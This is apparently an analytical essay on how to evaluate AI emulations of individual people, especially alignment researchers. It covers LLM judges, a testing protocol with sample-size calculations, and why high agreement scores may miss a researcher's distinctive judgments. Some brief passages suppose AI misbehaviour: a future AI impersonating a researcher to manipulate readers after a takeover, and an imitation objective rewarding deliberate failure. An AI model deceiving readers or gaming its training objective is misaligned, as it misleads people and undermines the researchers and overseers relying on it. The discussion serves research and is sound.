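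The meaning of a multiple-choice score depends partly on where the wrong options came from. In the microblog items, they are replies that other users wrote to similar posts. For the Telegram items, the paper describes them as real replies in one place and as written by GPT-5 in another. If GPT-5 wrote them, a model could pick the right answer by spotting the only human-written reply, without knowing anything about the user. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84% on the Telegram items.

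*SimBench* combines 20 datasets and covers 45 models. It tests how well models predict the answers of groups, so a high score is not evidence that a model can emulate any one member.

When an emulation writes its own replies, benchmarks usually have another language model score them, and there is good evidence that such judges agree with human raters. Du and colleagues compared GPT-5 with three annotators on 50 items where the judge had to pick the reply most like the person's. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.65 between GPT-5 and the annotators and 0.67 among the annotators. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), a study of role-playing chatbots, GPT-5.1's scores correlated with those of two annotators at 0.82 and 0.84, compared with 0.88 between the annotators. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) concludes from earlier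 research that good model judges match human raters about as well as human raters match one another. It also lists the judges' known biases towards longer answers, answers in certain positions, and text by models of their own family.

The last bias could affect the results of Du and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5 by five points at choosing replies, but when the models wrote replies and GPT-5 judged them, GPT-5 came out ahead by less than a point. Writing and choosing are different skills, so this doesn't prove that the judge was biased, though a judge from a third company would have removed the doubt.

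Other studies are less encouraging. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models two lines of dialogue from a novel, a script or an educational video and asked which of several characters had spoken the second. People were right 90.8% of the time and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 68.8%. The test kept only the quarter or so of its original items on which the model Qwen-max was not confident of the right answer. This exaggerates the gap, but a model that can't tell who is speaking is a poor judge of whether a character sounds right. In *PersonaFactory* (2026), four model judges tried to tell human text from machine text and were right 50.5% to 57.4% of the time. Human raters were right 55.3% of the time, so both were close to guessing, though the test had only 68 texts.

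These findings conflict less than they seem to. Model judges agree with human raters who don't know the person being imitated. Guo and colleagues showed that such raters can prefer an imitation to the real thing, so a model that agreed with them perfectly would make the same mistake. Balepur and colleagues' model judge similarly overrated suggestions tailored to particular researchers.

A judge can also give the right overall score for the wrong reasons. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) compares an overall score with separate scores for how a reply approaches the task, its attitude to the other person, and its language, and argues that the overall score is not enough to assess how well a model keeps to a persona.

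### A protocol for testing an emulation of one person

A better test can combine the strongest parts of these designs. The steps below assume the person is alive and willing to take part.

1. Decide what the emulation is for, and record in advance what score would count as success. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* recommends raising the standard of evidence as the use becomes more demanding, because a twin can pass at one level and fail at another.
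2. Write the questions after the model's cut-off date, about papers, events or arguments that are themselves new. Choose ones on which the person's colleagues disagree, since a generic model can answer the others. Most should have a fixed set of verdicts, and about 30 should also ask for a written paragraph.
3. Have the person answer first, and give the answers to a third party to keep sealed until the emulation has finished. Turn off the emulation's web search.
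4. Ask the person the same questions again several weeks later, without showing them their earlier answers. This gives the ceiling.
5. Put the same questions to the model with no information about the person, to the model with only their name, and to an emulation of a colleague in the same field, built in the same way. If the colleague's emulation does equally well, the model has learned the field and not the person.
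6. Recruit judges who know the person's work, and show them the written answers in pairs, with one real answer in each. In some pairs, the false answer should come from a colleague imitating the person, so that judges can't rely on spotting a machine.
7. Score substance and wording separately. For substance, have someone rewrite every answer in plain prose, and let the person check that the rewriting has kept their meaning. For wording, use the original text.

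The wording score should be highest when the model matches the person's habits, and lower when it exaggerates them. Schwitzgebel and colleagues counted the distinct five-word phrases in each set of answers that also occurred in Dennett's published work. DigiDan's answers had 124 in 3,240 words, or 38 per thousand words. Dennett's had 18 in 745 words, or 24 per thousand. A score that rose with the number of typical phrases would have ranked DigiDan above Dennett.

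The number of questions depends on the smallest difference that matters. Suppose that the emulation agrees with the person's verdicts 80% of the time and a baseline 70%. If the two answer separate sets of questions, the number that each needs is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of agreement. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is

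n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

| Baseline | Emulation | Questions needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | about 1,250 |
| 70% | 80% | about 290 |
| 70% | 90% | about 60 |

The protocol puts the same questions to the emulation and the baseline, which usually reduces the number of questions needed to detect a difference between them. If only the emulation is right on 15% of questions and only the baseline on 5%, about 155 questions are enough. This reduction disappears if the two make unrelated mistakes, so 300 is a safer target. The Columbia panel answered 500 questions in about two and a half hours. At that pace 300 would take an hour and a half, though verdicts on new papers would take far longer.

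Extra judges can't make up for too few questions. In the Dennett study, 25 experts made 250 picks on only ten questions, and their success rate ranged from 20% on one question to 80% on another. The published confidence interval for their average, 42% to 60%, accounts for the choice of experts. Accounting for the choice of questions instead would widen it to at least 36% to 66%.

The written answers will be the weakest part, because few people would write 300 paragraphs for a test. With 30 pairs and one judgment on each, the test would reliably detect a difference only if judges picked the real answer about 75% of the time.

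## What these results imply for emulating researchers

Much of the interest in emulated researchers comes from people working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, who fear that the field has too few good researchers and too little time. A copy could think faster than the original, and many copies could run at once, as the forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* points out. Users would also know in advance whose judgment they were getting. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the simplest version in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, where a "copycat" predicts what its user would do and does it, so in theory it never does anything the user wouldn't. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from the AI company Conjecture, calls for systems that reason as people do and stay within human limits, without copying anyone in particular. These systems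 could then speed up alignment research. *Project MIRI as a Service* proposes copying specific researchers, by fine-tuning the best available model on everything written by people at places like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment group, and making a better copy whenever a better model comes out.

### From a paragraph to a project

These experiments can make it seem that we are close to emulating researchers. Experts on Dennett picked out his answer from the model's only about half of the time, and the best simulations of interviewed Americans, without fine-tuning, matched 73% of their survey answers. In *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers*, John Wentworth gives the argument for planning to do this. By that argument, a model that imitates researchers will do no worse than they would have, and may do it sooner. That is true of a perfect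 imitation, but it holds for existing ones only if a model that writes a good paragraph can also do good work over months, if one that has a researcher's opinions also has their ability to solve problems, and if one that resembles a good researcher is right as often.

Nobody appears to have tested whether an emulation reacts to a month of research setbacks as the person would. Dennett's longest answer had 122 words, and the friends who tried to spot an emulation in conversation had ten minutes at most. A research project lasts months, and many of its decisions respond to something that has just gone wrong, such as a failed experiment or a gap in a proof.

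The gap between opinions and problem solving is wider, because a survey respondent only has to choose from a list of answers that somebody else wrote. A mathematician can believe a conjecture for decades without proving it, and a model that reproduces the belief exactly is no nearer to a proof. In Park and colleagues' study, the benefit of the interviews disappeared even in the much shorter step from attitudes to choices with real money. In the test on prominent AI researchers, human raters judged that at most 4% of a model's outputs reproduced the researcher's way of thinking.

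One reason may be that published work contains so little of the thinking that led to it. A commenter on *Why there is still one instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a post urging people to build copies of Yudkowsky (MIRI's co-founder) and other alignment researchers, suggests that a thousand pages of his unedited thoughts might significantly improve a model of him. Only he could supply them, and the commenter doubts he wants to. Papers also do little to make a model more capable. Fine-tuning on a physicist's articles shifts a model towards that physicist's subjects and phrases, but its ability to do the physicist's calculations probably depends mostly on the original model.

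Christiano noticed a related problem with average scores. In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, he imagines a program that answers questions by predicting what he would say. On a random 1% of occasions, it consults him and learns from his answer. In his first design, it learns from questions that are random strings of text. Nearly all such strings are meaningless, so the program could be right on 99.999% of them and wrong on every real question. He fixes this by training the program on the same kinds of question it will have to answer. Similarly, a model's score of 73% on a survey about religion, family and government is weak evidence of how often it would agree with a chemist on which reaction to try next.

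Scoring by resemblance can also reward the wrong behaviour. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but can knock them over just as the person does. A robot that always knocks them over matches the person in 5% of trials, while one that always stacks them never does, because the person never takes ten seconds. The best imitation is therefore a robot that always fails, even though the teacher would rather it stacked the blocks slowly.

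An emulated researcher could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a model can't find the kind of proof a researcher finds, but can write the kind of paragraph she writes when she is stuck. Training it to be as hard as possible to distinguish from her would then favour paragraphs about being stuck. Nobody has shown this happening in an emulation of a scientist, though DigiDan's overuse of Dennett's phrases was a mild case of copying what was easiest to copy.

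Wentworth raises a problem with asking a model for a person's future writing. A model trained to predict text estimates what would really appear under someone's name, not what that person would write after thirty years of undisturbed thought. If the model predicts that AI systems will have taken over by 2050, its most accurate version of a 2050 Wentworth post is one written by an AI pretending to be him, perhaps to manipulate readers. He advises asking only for the near future and reading the results before going further. He still thinks that someone with a sufficiently capable model, and no way to delay its release, should ask it for future alignment research, because he knows of no better immediate plan. An emulation would be most useful on problems the person never faced, but nobody can score it on those because there is no answer to compare with.

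### Twenty decisions in a row

Small disagreements add up over a long project. Suppose that an emulation makes the researcher's choice with probability p at every decision, and that each decision is independent of the others. The chance that it follows the same path through n decisions is

pⁿ

Twenty is a low estimate of the number of decisions in a research project, which include choosing a question, a method, a first experiment and a comparison, and deciding when to give up.

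| Agreement on each decision | Chance of the same path through 20 decisions |
|---|---|
| 73% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The 12% figure assumes that disagreements are independent, which is a strong assumption. An emulation with 90% agreement would never follow the researcher's path if it always went wrong on the same two decisions, but would follow it nine times out of ten if all its disagreements fell in one project out of ten. The same average agreement is therefore compatible with following the path anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time.

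Also, the researcher would not follow an identical path a second time. Park and colleagues' participants repeated 79.5% of their survey answers after two weeks. Someone that inconsistent about research decisions would repeat all twenty decisions about 1% of the time, and we wouldn't conclude that a different person had made the second attempt. People are probably more consistent about their own work than about survey questions, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

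A different path may be just as good, too. If a share g of the emulation's departures does no harm, the chance of getting through the project without a harmful one is

[p + (1 − p)g]ⁿ

An emulation that agrees with the researcher on 90% of decisions has a 36% chance of making twenty decisions without a harmful departure if half of its departures are harmless, and a 67% chance if four-fifths are. These figures may be too low, because the calculation assumes that harmful choices are never corrected. Researchers notice that an experiment was badly designed and run a better one, and a competent emulation could do the same.

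Nobody knows g for an emulation of one scientist. The nearest evidence is Zhong and colleagues' blind review, in which experienced reviewers rated AI proposals and human papers from 2026. None of the proposals imitated a particular person, but half shared an idea with one of the papers and half did not, so one can compare the two groups.

| Documents (48 of each) | Overall rating | Expected success |
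|---|---|---|
| AI proposals that matched a paper | 39 | 54 |
| AI proposals that matched none | 38 | 47 |
| Papers that matched a proposal | 50 | 69 |
| Papers that matched none | 49 | 72 |

Proposals that departed from what people would have done scored only a point lower in overall rating but about eight points lower in expected success. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were weaker ideas, not opportunities that people had overlooked. The drop in expected success makes that a reasonable reading, though with 48 proposals in each group the difference could be partly luck. If it is real, such departures do some harm on average, but not severe harm.

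### Losing the unusual judgments

An average of the differences between an emulation and the person it emulates doesn't show where those differences occur. Simulated people tend to drift towards the model's default answer, so an emulation is most likely to be wrong where the person disagrees with everyone else. That error may be tolerable in a survey of public opinion, but it could be serious when emulating a researcher, whose colleagues may want her opinion because it differs from their own.

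Suppose that a referee judges 100 proposals and agrees with the usual opinion in her field on 95 of them. A model that always gives the usual opinion, using no information about her, matches her 95% of the time. An emulation that also recovers two of her five disagreements, without inventing any, matches her 97% of the time. If she earned her reputation on those disagreements, the emulation still misses three of the five judgments that made her worth copying, despite its high overall agreement.

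The best evidence for this effect is that models predicting Supreme Court justices' votes from profiles gave most dissenters the majority's answer. The evidence from reward models that learned two PhD researchers' taste from their ratings is weaker, because each researcher's model predicted the other's ratings almost as well as those of the researcher it was trained on.

In Zhong and colleagues' blind review, the papers that no AI proposal had matched scored about as well as the papers that one had, so the ideas the models missed were no worse than the ones they found. The proposals were also repetitive. On a scale of variety from 0 to 100%, the human papers in machine learning systems scored 85%. Proposals by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 17% when the model could choose any subject in the field, and 53% when each agent had its own topic and could see earlier proposals. Another model, K2 Horizon,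 nearly matched the papers' variety under the second arrangement, but its proposals covered only 1.3% of the content of the human ideas, compared with 13.6% for other human papers. More variety therefore didn't bring the models' choices closer to people's.

The commenter who wanted Yudkowsky's unedited thoughts often asks models to criticise drafts as Yudkowsky would, and finds that their answers lack the "extreme unique insight" of the real Yudkowsky. He knew which answers came from a machine, so his judgement is no better as evidence than the opinions of people who own an AI double, although he presumably hoped the models would do better.

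Several steps of this argument remain inference. No study has counted how many of a scientist's minority opinions an emulation reproduces, or measured how much of a scientist's value lies in such opinions. Some excellent researchers are valuable because they are careful or quick. However, in Gu and colleagues' test on AI researchers, the habit that three of the four models picked up best from older papers was avoiding approaches that the researcher had criticised. An emulation may therefore reproduce an unusual opinion that a researcher has argued for in print much better than an unusual instinct that she never wrote down.

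Many unusual opinions are wrong, so an emulation that replaced a researcher's eccentric views with standard ones might give better advice than she does on most questions, while being a worse copy of her. But in a field where one good idea can matter more than a hundred merely sound ones, the few eccentric views she is right about may be nearly all of what makes her worth emulating.

Running many copies doesn't bring the lost judgments back. If each copy's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ, the error in the average of n copies has variance

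σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If copies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten copies still has 55% of the variance of one copy, and the average of a million has 50%. Copies of one emulation run on the same weights and records, so their errors should be highly correlated. Developers already have to work against this sameness. In an experiment described in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 slightly different instructions so that they would not all pursue nearly the same idea. This may produce nine different approaches without producing the one that a particular absent researcher would have taken.

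### Competence without a match

These results describe current emulations, which have been improving. Park and colleagues' simulations matched participants much more closely when given their interviews and survey answers. The improvement came from these personal records, since a smaller model fine-tuned on other participants matched 75.2% of survey answers with the records and only 62.2% with demographic facts alone. The interviews, which accounted for much of the improvement, averaged about 6,500 words, less than many scientists write in a single paper. A willing scientist could also provide drafts, referee reports, lab notebooks and hundreds of rated ideas, and nobody appears to have put all of these into one emulation. The poor results for named scientists come from attempts that used papers alone, so they are weak evidence of how well an emulation could do with a full record.

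The stronger objection is that useful research may require competence, not resemblance to a particular scientist. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 6 September 2026) describes how models contribute to the company's research without imitating anyone. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for every day of human work. An emulation of one scientist would have to be very good to be more useful than these agents.

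In the same account, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. These are a company's preliminary figures about its own product, and it used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded. But they suggest that the skilled execution of research doesn't depend on a particular person. A faithful emulation would be most valuable for judging what is worth doing, but that is where the evidence for fidelity is weakest.

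How far an AI researcher can get on competence alone, without emulating a particular person, probably depends on whether its results can be scored. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The strongest methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had practised on. Anthropic says it chose this task partly because public benchmarks already measure many of the failures, and contrasts them with problems that are harder to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't say. An agent can improve a benchmark score by trial and error, whatever its style of thought. On problems without a benchmark, somebody has to decide whether an idea is any good, and a merely capable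 model can't easily replace a researcher with a record of good decisions.

This suggests using an emulation for something more modest than doing someone's research. It could be a first reader, predicting what the researcher would probably think of the thousands of ideas and results that agents produce and she has no time to read. Christiano's arrangement, in which the real person answers a random 1% of the questions, would work well here. Out of 10,000 verdicts she would give 100 herself, and if the emulation disagreed with her on a tenth of all questions, the sample would include about ten disagreements. But a random sample would rarely include the unusual cases, so she should also look at some ideas and results that the emulation rejected and other judges liked. A commenter on *Project MIRI as a Service* proposed a similar check before anyone relied on a copy, in which researchers would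 answer the same questions as their copies and rate how well the copies could substitute for them. Such checks measure agreement, so they can't settle whether a copy deserves the trust that the researcher earned by being right.
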